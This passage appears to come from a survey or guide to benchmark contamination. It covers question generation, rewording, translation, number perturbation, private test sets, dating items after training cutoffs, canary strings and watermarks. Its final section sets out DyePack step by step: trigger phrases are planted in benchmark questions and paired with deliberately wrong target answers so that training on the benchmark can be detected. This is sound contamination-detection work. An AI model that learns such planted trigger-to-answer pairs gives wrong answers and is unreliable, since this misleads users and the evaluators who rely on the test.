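Language models have since made it much cheaper to write new items. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* introduces FLAME, a system that generates multiple-choice questions from textbooks. From 84 chapters of five books on machine learning and finance, it produced 1,854 questions for about $515 in model fees. It works roughly as follows:

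1. Remove the exercises from each chapter, so that the system can't copy them.
2. Have Gemini 3.1 Pro summarise the chapter's concepts and how they depend on one another.
3. Have the same model work out a chain of steps that leads from these concepts to a result, and only then write a question that requires those steps.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.6 check the reasoning and the answer options, and send faulty questions back for repair.
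5. Delete questions that are too similar to others from the same chapter.

Removing the exercises doesn't guarantee that the questions are new, because Gemini may have memorized exercises during its own training. The best evidence that they are new is the TS-Guessing comparison described earlier, where models filled in missing options much less often on these questions than on older benchmarks. That comparison covered only questions with short options, numbers or formulas, where it is reasonable to expect an exact match.

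The models' training data probably includes the textbooks, or at least other texts that explain the same ideas. This overlap isn't contamination if the benchmark is meant to test knowledge of machine learning and the ability to apply it.

A benchmark may also favour the language model that wrote it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 98% to 100% of the machine-learning questions correctly, depending on the type of question, compared with 87% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 84% to 91% for GPT-5.4. Gemini may be better at the subject, but it also wrote the questions and the reference answers. Errors in the answer key are too rare to explain a lead of about 10 points, but Gemini may have tended to write questions that are easy for it. A builder could check this by having a different model write a second set of questions from the same chapters.

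### What rebuilding costs

Rebuilding an item can introduce mistakes. To measure the error rate in FLAME's questions, an expert in each field solved a random sample and compared the results with the reference answers. The experts found 3 wrong answers among 100 machine-learning questions, all caused by a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor, and none among 80 corporate finance questions or 22 personal finance questions.

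These rates compare well with the estimates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU that *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* cites. But the samples are small, and finding no errors among 22 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Checking questions also takes much more work than writing them. The experts, who also reviewed a sample of questions that strong models had got wrong, needed about 24 minutes per question. At that rate, checking all 1,854 questions would take more than 700 hours.

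A rebuilt task can also lose information that the original contained, and a model can then fail even if it has the needed ability. Li and colleagues asked three outside reviewers to read 24 of their task descriptions without seeing the solutions. All three found 11 of them complete, but at least one reviewer thought that another 11 left the correct answer open. The researchers had also mixed in six descriptions that lacked a key sentence. Two reviewers noticed the problem in all six, but the third noticed it in only three.

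This makes it harder to interpret a drop in score from an original benchmark to its rebuilt version. The model may have lost the benefit of having seen the original items, or the new version may be harder or less clear. Builders sometimes change the difficulty on purpose. FLAME's developers left out easy and medium questions because they barely distinguished between models. Xu and colleagues removed reminders of earlier definitions from their questions so that models had to keep track of them. Such changes can improve a benchmark, but they rule out a direct comparison with the old scores.

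A builder who wants to compare a model's scores on the original and rebuilt versions needs evidence that the two are equally hard. One way to get it is to test both versions on people, or on older models that can't have seen either. If they also do worse on the rebuilt version, exposure can't be the reason for their lower scores.

Rebuilt tasks also tend to be smaller and tidier than the ones people face at work. Half of the tasks in the Datalog benchmark have 10 or fewer input facts in their first test case, and the collection leaves out industrial programs with hundreds of rules and millions of facts. LongDS has only three tasks on sports, because Xu and colleagues excluded many sports notebooks with large datasets or slow computations. Its tasks also require numbers where a real analyst would often draw a chart.

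Invented data can be even less realistic. Real datasets have missing values, inconsistent spellings and undocumented columns, and a builder who generates data has to think of these faults and add them. If a benchmark is partly meant to test how well models handle messy data, its builder may do better to keep a real dataset and write new questions about it, as LongDS did, and accept that some models will have been trained on the data.

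## Normalising surface form

A builder can change an item's surface form (its wording, notation, names, option order and layout) without changing its content. Surface form often reveals where an item came from. If a builder pools questions from three exams, one exam may write "12%" and another "12 per cent", and one may label options with letters and another with numbers. A model trained on one of the exams could recognise its style and recall the answers.

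The builder normalises the items by rewriting them all in one style, so that none shows traces of its source. A style sheet might require digits instead of number words, one fact per sentence, roles ("a baker") instead of personal names, the task at the end, and answer options in alphabetical or numerical order.

### The baker problem in four versions

Paraphrase, perturbation and translation also change how an item looks. Here is what each change does to the baker problem, whose original answer is 600:

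| Change | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A baker bakes 12 trays each morning. Each tray holds 40 rolls. Customers buy 9 of the trays each morning. A school receives the other trays. Find the number of rolls that the school receives in 5 mornings. | 600 |
| Paraphrase | A school gets whatever the bakery next door hasn't sold by midday. If the bakery makes a dozen forty-roll trays a day and sells nine of those trays, how many rolls reach the pupils in five days? | 600 |
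| Perturbation | The original wording, but with fourteen trays of thirty rolls, eight trays sold and four mornings | 720 |
| Translation | Chaque matin, un boulanger cuit douze plaques de quarante petits pains… | 600 |

Paraphrasing rewords an item in no particular style, so a builder could paraphrase each item in a benchmark differently, whereas normalisation applies the same rules to every item. Perturbation changes the numbers or entities and therefore the answer, so a model that reproduces the memorised answer, "600", gets the item wrong.

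Builders can check their normalisation with a simple word-counting classifier, like the one Meeus and colleagues used on Wikipedia texts. If the classifier can still predict which exam an item came from, some marks of the source remain. The items compared should be on the same subject, because otherwise the classifier could separate them by topic.

Normalising makes it harder for a model to recognise an item by its style or exact wording. But the underlying question stays the same, and a model may recognise that too.

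### Whether the advantage survives rewording

Singh's controlled experiment measured how much exposure adds to a score and also tested whether rewording removes that advantage. Singh generated 2,048 tasks, half on SQL database queries and half on short Python programs. In one Python task, for example, the program must keep only the records whose value reaches a certain threshold. The model sees four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9) and an arbitrary key that identifies the task. A private registry links the key to the correct threshold, which can't be inferred from the task itself. Before using a task, Singh ran all four options on hidden data to make sure that exactly one passed every test and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

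Singh then fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with LoRA, which leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each model had two adapters per language, one for each half of the tasks. Every answer appeared in the training data in two formats, 32 times each.

Both adapters and the unmodified model answered each task 16 times in three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a version with new names for all the tables, columns or data fields. Over both models, this came to 589,824 answers. Exposure added the following numbers of percentage points:

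| Model and language | Original | Paraphrase | New field names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

On average, paraphrasing removed almost none of the advantage, and renaming the fields removed about a third. The reduction from renaming occurred in only two of the four combinations.

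The paraphrases were an easy test for recall, though, because they kept the key and the four options word for word. One of the two training formats contained only the key, the options and the answer, so the adapters could learn to connect the key directly with the answer. Rewording the rest of the task wouldn't affect this. Ordinary benchmark items have no such key, although a rare gene or an unusual combination of numbers might play the same role.

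The size of the effects also depends on the set-up. Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, and the models only had to choose among four options. Each combination had one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the reported margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues' small models lost nearly all of their advantage when the researchers rephrased the problems, because the models had learnt only the wording. Rewording therefore stops a model from recalling a memorised string, but it doesn't stop a model from using a learnt association between a problem's content and its answer.

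Lan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math suggest that much of the advantage from exposure to a real benchmark may survive paraphrasing. The model scored 18 points higher on the original MATH problems than on versions with new numbers, and paraphrasing removed only about a third of that gap. The gap measures the advantage from exposure if the model's score on the versions with new numbers shows what it could do without exposure.

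### Exposure in another language

Translation changes every word of an item, so it should be the most thorough form of rewording. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested whether exposure to test questions in one language raises scores in another. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on English practice questions for MMLU. For some versions, they added Arabic translations of 10%, 50% or all of the test questions. They gave every version the test in English.

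All four models' scores rose steadily with the share of Arabic test questions included. With all the questions included, Mistral's score increased from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma's from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%.

Some of these gains may come from practice rather than exposure to the test questions. The researchers can't rule this out because they had no comparison group trained on Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may just have become better at following the answer format.

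The usual tests would have missed the exposure. Min-K%++, a newer version of Min-K% Prob, had an AUC of 0.33 to 0.44 on the English questions, which is worse than chance. TS-Guessing gave a clear signal mainly for Llama. When the researchers shuffled the options and hid a wrong one, Llama trained on half of the Arabic questions gave the hidden option's original letter 64.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reordering the options stops a remembered letter from helping.

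XQuAD is a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, so knowing a question in advance helps less than on tests without a passage. Two models improved with exposure, but Mistral's score collapsed when its training data included the whole Arabic test.

As another sign of exposure, Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen, the share of questions with matching answers rose from 9.0% to 79.9% after training on half of the Arabic test. But Mistral gained the most points with only a modest rise in consistency, and a model that knows the subject should also answer consistently. The researchers therefore present consistency as a clue rather than proof.

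### Twenty rewriting strategies compared

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* compares 20 ways of rewriting a benchmark, using five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model on the original and rewritten items, then trained it on the originals and tested it on the rewritten items again. "Mild" training made one pass over the benchmark mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples, while "intensive" training made three passes over the benchmark alone.

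They scored each strategy on two measures:

fidelity = 1 − share of items on which the clean model's result differs between the original and the rewritten version

resistance = 1 − share of rewritten items on which the model's result differs before and after training on the originals

Here, a result is a model's right or wrong answer to one item. Comparing only total scores could miss a problem, because a model might get only items 1 and 2 right in the original and only items 4 and 5 right in the rewritten version. Its score would be the same, but the rewritten benchmark would measure something different.

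These are some of the results for MMLU:

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance (mild) | Resistance (intensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Shuffled options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
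| New question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

With the benchmark items unchanged, intensive training on them altered the result on about 15 in 100. MPA rewords the question and options, adds context and a wrong option, and shuffles the options. It reduced this figure to 11, but it also changed a clean model's results on 31 of 100 items.

None of the 16 strategies that keep an item's meaning was significantly more resistant than leaving the items unchanged on all five benchmarks. The other four strategies have a language model write a new question based on the old one. They were more resistant on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77.

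Normalisation in the strict sense applies one style to the whole benchmark, which none of the 20 strategies does. But it uses several of the same changes, such as new sentence structure, synonyms and a new order of options. Since these changes alone made little difference on most benchmarks, normalising the surface form probably offers only slight protection.

RepliQA was an exception. Its questions are about invented people and events, and models have to write the answers themselves. Intensive training altered the result on 40% of items when the questions were left in English, but on only 4% when they were translated into Chinese. The models had apparently learnt the invented facts in English and couldn't use them in Chinese. Exposure did carry over from Arabic to English in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions about real subjects,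 where a slight preference for the right option is enough.

Extensive rewriting can also make the reference answer wrong. MPA turned the question "At what age can you vote?" into one about the United States, so the original answer no longer applied. A builder who uses a language model to normalise thousands of items needs people to check for such changes.

### Whether a lower score means memorisation

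Researchers also use rewording to look for contamination. A model that scores lower on reworded items may have memorised the original wording, or it may be brittle, meaning that its answers depend on wording even for questions it has never seen. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that paraphrasing a school science test lowered the scores of two small models, but did not determine which explanation was right.

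*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* favours memorisation as the explanation for lower scores on reworded questions. The study used 100 MMLU questions in six subjects, about 17 per subject, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase, and the other described people or things instead of naming them, so that "the capital of Australia" might become "the capital of the country that hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics". Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. On the indirect versions, scores fell by 19.8 points in law and ethics but only 2.1 in history.

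The paper links the large drops to an earlier web search that found many MMLU questions online, but this link is weak. The ethics questions came from MMLU's Moral Scenarios section, whereas the striking search result was for philosophy, where six of nine questions were online. For professional subjects, which include law, the search found 12.7% of questions online, slightly below the test-wide average of 13.8%. Science and technical subjects had the highest share, at 18.1%, yet mathematics lost only 5.1 points.

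The indirect versions are also harder, because the model first has to work out what the question is about. With 17 questions per subject, three bad rewrites that misled all six models would lower a subject's score by almost 18 points. The paper gives two different figures for the average drop on the indirect versions, 7.0 and 11.5 points.

GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. It wrote the paraphrases itself, which may have helped. But if memorised wording had been important to its score, it should have done worse on the paraphrases.

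In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at such changes question by question. They tested 13 models on several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks, with randomness switched off. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the problems in their original wording. When the researchers scored each problem by the model's most common result across the different wordings, it lost 1.8 problems in every 100 and gained 1.3, so its score hardly changed.

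Memorised wording can explain why scores fall when problems are reworded, but not why they sometimes rise. Faghih and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. Their results don't rule out contamination, however. Every model's average score over all wordings of the GSM8K problems was 3.3 to 6.4 points below its score on the original wording, and some of the losses may come from memorised items.

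Faulty paraphrases could account for much of that gap. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, that both versions meant exactly the same thing. The other 2% to 8% are in doubt, but a stricter check of the paraphrases didn't change the researchers' conclusions.

### Comparing old items with new ones

To separate memorisation from brittleness, a builder can reword new items, which the model cannot have seen, in the same way as the old ones. Any drop on the new items must come from brittleness or from faults in the rewriting. Only the additional drop on the old items points to memorisation:

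excess drop = (original − reworded score on old items) − (original − reworded score on new items)

If rewording lowers the score by 10 points on the old items and by 4 on the new ones, the excess is 6 points. Chen and colleagues used the same reasoning when they disguised code bases from before and after the models' release.

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to this one on four benchmarks of different ages, which ask a model to turn English questions into SQL queries. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question. The researchers ranked these by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's, then tested six models on each rank.

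On Spider (2018), even the closest paraphrases lowered scores, and the most distant ones lowered every model's score by more than 10 points. On two benchmarks from 2019, scores stayed steady for close paraphrases but fell for more distant ones. On BIRD (2023), scores barely changed.

The researchers summarised the trend with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of ranks:

τ = (pairs in which the more distant paraphrase scores higher − pairs in which it scores lower) / all pairs

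The older benchmarks had average values of about −0.7 to −0.9. Ten ranks make 45 pairs, and a value of −0.9 means the more distant paraphrase scored lower in about 43 of them. For BIRD, the values ranged from −0.46 to −0.11, and most were compatible with no trend.

One would expect this if models had memorised the older benchmarks, but Spider and BIRD differ in question style and difficulty as well as age. BIRD was also already public when developers trained the six models, so it isn't a clean comparison. In a check of 100 Spider questions, people judged slightly more than 85% of the paraphrases equivalent to the original. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain part of the drop. They don't explain why it grew with distance, since the share of faulty paraphrases didn't depend on rank.

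Some newer models seem fairly robust to rewording on tests they are unlikely to have seen. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored information about a user, paraphrased 50 of its items and found that most failure rates changed only slightly. In one category, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 36% to 34%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%, which is four more failures out of 50 items.

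Rewording can even raise scores, and researchers disagree about what that means. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model pass 100 test questions to another copy, which answered them. In the comparison condition, several copies each deleted part of each question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant text, and the answering copy received all of their versions. Several models sometimes scored higher with the damaged versions than with the complete question.

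Song and colleagues argue that the fragments had combined into cues that reactivated memorised test material. But Faghih and colleagues found that models could also improve by paraphrasing a question themselves before answering it. Seeing several versions of a question may make it easier to understand, so a higher score doesn't establish that the question was in the training data.

### Changing the numbers

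Perturbing an item gives clearer evidence than rewording it, because a remembered answer is then wrong. The best-known attempt, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. It reported that 25 models did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals, and suggested that language models had limited ability to reason logically.

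Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all of them open-weight. A problem and its 50 variants are not independent, because a hard template makes all of them hard. The researchers therefore gave each template its own baseline:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × v + c × size

Here a is the baseline for the template, v is 0 for the original and 1 for a variant, and b measures the effect of being a variant. The last term adjusts for arithmetic difficulty. Size is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the problem. For the normalised baker problem, it is log 12 + log 40 + log 9 + log 5, or about 4.3.

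Without the last term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and about one would be expected by chance. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although *GSM-Symbolic* had stated that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

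The researchers also tried other prompts, including some that asked the model to write a Python program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of the new prompts. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learnt in training.

All of the retested models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, ran a small trial on newer models by renaming every symbol in 30 problems. GPT-5.2's score rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, and Gemini 3's fell from 40.0% to 33.3%. Each change amounts to two problems, so the trial showed no sign of a collapse in scores but could easily have missed a moderate effect.

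Builders who alter items should therefore keep the new numbers about as large as the old ones. They should also group variants by template when testing each change for significance, instead of treating 5,000 variants as separate questions.

### How rewording defeats developers' filters

Builders may not notice that rewriting an item can hide its original wording from developers who remove test material from their training data, because those developers search for the text that the builder released. The filters in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* and *FLUX* (2026), which introduces a training corpus, both look for shared runs of words. The first used the full published wording of 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. The second compared about 62 million documents with nine benchmarks and removed 243 documents.

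Suppose a builder finds the baker problem on a teacher's website and publishes only the normalised version. The longest run of words the two versions share is "a baker bakes", so a developer's filter will remove copies of the published item but leave the teacher's page, with the original problem and its answer, in the training data. If the builder had published the original wording, the filter could have removed the teacher's page too.

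Whether rewording helps therefore depends on how well developers filter. Let c be the share of original copies that a filter would catch if the builder published the original wording, and let s be the share of the exposure effect that survives rewording. If the effect is proportional to the number of copies, publishing the original wording leaves 1 − c of the inflation and publishing only a reworded version leaves s. Rewording is better only if

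s < 1 − c

In Lan and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-Math, about two-thirds of the advantage survived paraphrasing (s ≈ 2/3). At that value, publishing the original wording is better than rewording it if the developer's filter catches more than a third of the copies. If the developer doesn't filter, rewording is better. The builder usually doesn't know which case applies, and it may differ between models in the same results table.

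One remedy is to give developers the original texts as well, so that they can filter for both versions. But publishing the originals puts another copy of each on the web and gives anyone who wants to cheat a list of what to train on. Sending them privately limits this risk, but the builder then has to trust each developer that receives them, and developers that don't receive them can't filter for them.

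The builder could also publish only hashes, which are short codes computed from text. The builder would cut the originals into runs of 13 words and hash each run. Developers would do the same with their training data and delete documents with matching hashes. They wouldn't need to see the originals, but anyone with a large crawl of the web could use the hashes to find the pages the builder had used. Like other word filters, the hashes would also miss paraphrases.

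Filtering out the originals can also remove useful training text, especially if an item came from a textbook chapter and the developer deletes whole documents. Developers may not accept that loss for a benchmark they don't report. The K2 Team, for example, removed matches only for the benchmarks on which it reports results, so a builder who supplies the originals can't assume that developers will filter them out.

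## Withholding, dating and marking items

Mixing, rebuilding and normalising change what an item contains. A builder can also leave the content unchanged and control who sees the item, when it is released, and what hidden marks it carries.

### Keeping items private

A rebuilt item has no old copies, but new copies appear as soon as the builder publishes it. The builder can prevent this by keeping the test set private, running the models on it and publishing only the scores, so crawlers never find the items. This stops direct copying but not derivative contamination, since the sources of the items may still be public.

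The builder also has to show the items to the models. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps SAT questions secret too, but a student can remember and pass on only a few of them. To test a closed model, the builder has to send the full text of every question through the model's interface, so the developer could log the entire test in a single run.

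The developer's log of the queries would not include the reference answers, which stay with the builder, but the developer could have experts or a stronger model work them out. A developer may promise not to train on logged queries, but the builder can't check whether it keeps the promise. A private set is therefore certain to be unseen only the first time a builder uses it on a developer's models.

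The builder could avoid the interface by running the test on its own computers or in a secure environment that a third party controls. This often isn't feasible for proprietary models, because their developers would have to hand over the parameters (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*).

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items. OpenAI could estimate that 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken because it could read them, but nobody outside the benchmark's team can check the 858 held-out tasks. Truong and colleagues add that some organisations build and run a private benchmark while selling services to the companies they rank, which gives them a reason to favour their clients. The paper recommends keeping the items private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so, as the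 College Board does for the SAT. Outsiders can then judge whether the test makes sense, but they still can't find wrong answers in the key.

A public-private split is a compromise between publishing all the items and withholding them all. If the builder divides the items at random and publishes one half, readers can judge the quality of the private half from the public one. Comparing a model's scores on public and private items, as with SWE-bench Pro, can also suggest that the model saw the public items in training.

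This check needs many items. Suppose each half has 500 items and a model would score 80% on both without exposure. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points by chance alone, so a gap of less than about 5 points is weak evidence of exposure. The check also cannot detect any advantage that carries over to the private half, as it did with Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries.

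### Do private benchmarks last longer?

One study appears to show that secrecy makes little difference. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models from one another. The researchers measure this with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

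R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the gap is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. For example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, and SE was 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

This formula does not measure exposure. Five models would all score close to 100% on MATH-500, and so saturate it, whether they had memorised the items or were simply good at mathematics. If only one of the five had trained on the items, its lead would widen the gap and make the benchmark look less saturated. LiveBench, whose builders update it regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Those models have similar scores, but the index does not show why.

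LiveBench's high index also reflects how the study calculates noise. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n items as if it had only √n, so LiveBench's 1,000 items count as about 32. If all 1,000 counted, its index would be about 0.70. Counting every item changes the ranking of the 60 benchmarks little, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation band (the study uses five).

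The comparison between public and private benchmarks is weaker still, because only 4 of the 60 were private. Overall, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. Even if the true rate for private benchmarks were only 20%, there would be an 18% chance that at least two of the four were saturated, which would look much like the overall rate. The study found no sign that private benchmarks last longer, but it could easily have missed a real advantage.

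Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, whether or not its items are public, although their data can't establish the cause. That possibility is a good reason to replace items regularly, but it isn't evidence that private items leak.

### Writing items after the cutoff

An item written after a model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data, can't have been in that data. Benchmark builders who know when an item was written can therefore show that it wasn't in a model's training data without searching that data. LiveCodeBench, for instance, collects programming problems from contests and records the date of each contest, so users can select problems from after a given model's cutoff.

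Other builders generate the new items automatically. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates MMBench, a test for models that interpret images. The system searches for recent images and has several models write questions about them. For each question, it also produces a plan for working out the answer with software tools. A language model that can't see the image then checks the answer against the tools' output.

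An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. The new version has about 5,900 items, and a manual check found 96.06% of the answers correct. If that rate holds for all the items, about 230 answers are wrong.

The questions are new, but a model may already have been trained on some of the images. When the system searches by keyword, it accepts only images uploaded within a one-year window. However, people can upload old photographs at any time, and the window could begin before a recent model's training cutoff.

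The model's cutoff is uncertain too. Developers announce it, and Angulo and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify it. The announced date may also apply only to pre-training, with newer text used in post-training. A builder can allow for this by leaving several months between the announced cutoff and the date of the earliest item.

A bigger problem is that new items, like those in GSM1K, are new only to models trained before the items were published. To compare several models fairly, the builder can use only items published after the latest of the models' training cutoffs.

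Suppose a benchmark gains 40 items a month and the builder tests two models at the end of October, one with a cutoff at the end of January and the other with a cutoff at the end of July. The first model could be tested on the 360 items added since its cutoff, but only 120 items are new to both models. For a model that scores 60%, using 120 items instead of 360 raises the standard error from 2.6 to 4.5 points. The builder could keep the items private so that they stay usable for longer, but would then face the problems of a private set.

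A newly written item can also have an answer that was known before the model's training cutoff. Angulo and colleagues give the example of predicting which gene causes a disease using only evidence from before the discovery. A model trained after the discovery has already learned the answer, which they call temporal contamination. To avoid it, the builder has to ask about outcomes that nobody knew at the cutoff.

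New items can also follow old templates. Liu and colleagues deliberately choose new images using recurring visual patterns from MMBench, so that scores on the two versions remain comparable. Across six models, average scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.89. But a model trained on MMBench-style questions keeps its advantage on the new ones. Dating rules out memorisation of the specific question, but builders still need altered or differently designed items to find out how much the model depends on the template.

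### Is a drop after the cutoff evidence of contamination?

If a model does much better on items from before its training cutoff than on later ones, it may have trained on the older items. In a 2023 test that Truong and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones, but the recent problems might have been harder.

Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to rule out the possibility that scores drop after a cutoff because the problems became harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) makes this comparison on 1,055 dated problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a significant drop at their own cutoff, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.017, based on how often randomly reassigned dates produced an equally large effect. No model showed a significant drop at another model's cutoff. If the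 problems had become harder on a particular date, the models should have dropped together.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the drop depends on how the builder writes the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from a 26-month period and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from them into 1,643 questions, each requiring at least five steps of reasoning. They tested eight models whose cutoffs fell within that period.

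Averaged over both subjects, the models scored 2.19 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the papers' abstracts. On abstracts from an earlier dataset, scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cutoff for all three models tested. On 400 papers from the new collection, scores fell by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points for three other models. These smaller drops could be due to chance. Five blanks per paper gave about 2,000 in total, so the standard error of each drop would be about 2 points even if the papers were split equally between earlier and later ones.

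Rewriting had a similar effect on existing benchmarks. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the originals but none on the rewritten versions. On questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewriting reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 to 5.0 points and turned GPT-4's 1.0-point drop into a 2.8-point gain.

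The researchers tested whether rewriting makes a model rely less on the source, using a version of OLMo 2 and 40 papers known to be in its training data. They ranked these papers and 9,960 other documents with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for the fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the questions written by o4-mini.

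Those 40 papers were certainly in the training data, so the absence of a drop doesn't show that a model never saw the source. Training on a paper may help little with a five-step question about it, in which case the scores aren't inflated. Or the later questions may have been easier, which would hide the effect of exposure. Zhang, Dev and colleagues consider this possible, because the growing number of preprints may include more trivial results.

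*InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, looked for sudden changes in six models' scores by the problems' year of release and found only gradual ones. This does not rule out that the models had trained on some of the problems. Each point on the curves is the average over all problems from that year onwards, which smooths out any sudden change. And if a model had trained on most of the problems, there would be no clean period to compare.

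A drop that appears only at each model's own cutoff is therefore fairly good evidence of exposure, but a flat curve doesn't show that a model hasn't seen the items.

### Canary strings and watermarks

Marking an item helps developers find it, or helps the builder find out later that a model trained on it, but it doesn't keep the item out of training data.

The simplest mark is a canary string, a long random code that the builder puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers who want to keep the benchmark out of their training data can delete any document that contains the code, without knowing the items. This works only if developers filter for the code, and only on copies that include it. Someone who discusses the baker problem on a forum will probably copy the question and leave out the code.

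A canary string can also provide evidence that a model trained on a benchmark. Nobody can guess a random code of 32 hexadecimal digits, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that reproduces it must have been exposed to it. But the source could be a list of known canary strings rather than the benchmark. A model that can't reproduce the code may still have trained on the items.

A builder can also watermark the wording by having a language model rephrase each item with a slight preference for words from a secret, randomly chosen list. A model that trains on the items may pick up the same preference. Because the list is random, the builder can calculate how often a model that had not trained on the items would show the preference by chance. But the effect on any one word is tiny, so detecting it generally takes many items and access to the model's word-by-word predictions. Al-Lawati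 and colleagues point out that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, can remove deliberate changes to its wording.

### Planting wrong answers

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, describe a kind of mark that a builder can detect from a model's answers alone. They named it after the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. For a multiple-choice benchmark, it works as follows:

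1. Choose several trigger phrases that would look natural at the end of a question, such as a remark telling the reader to trust their intuition.
2. For each phrase, pick one answer option at random, say D. This is the target.
3. Add the phrase to a number of questions, and give D as the correct answer to all of them, whether or not it is.
4. Mix these marked questions with the ordinary ones and publish the benchmark. In the researchers' experiments, a tenth of the questions were marked.
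5. To test a model later, give it the marked questions and note which option it chooses most often for each phrase.
6. Count the phrases for which that option is the target.

A model that never trained on the benchmark has no way of knowing the targets. It might always choose D when it is unsure, but the builder picked the targets at random, so for each phrase the chance of a match is 1 in K, where K is the number of options. With B phrases, the chance of at least t matches is

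FPR = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With a single phrase and ten options, the false-positive rate is 10%, which is far too high for an accusation. With eight phrases, the chance of seven or more matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

or about one in 1.4 million.

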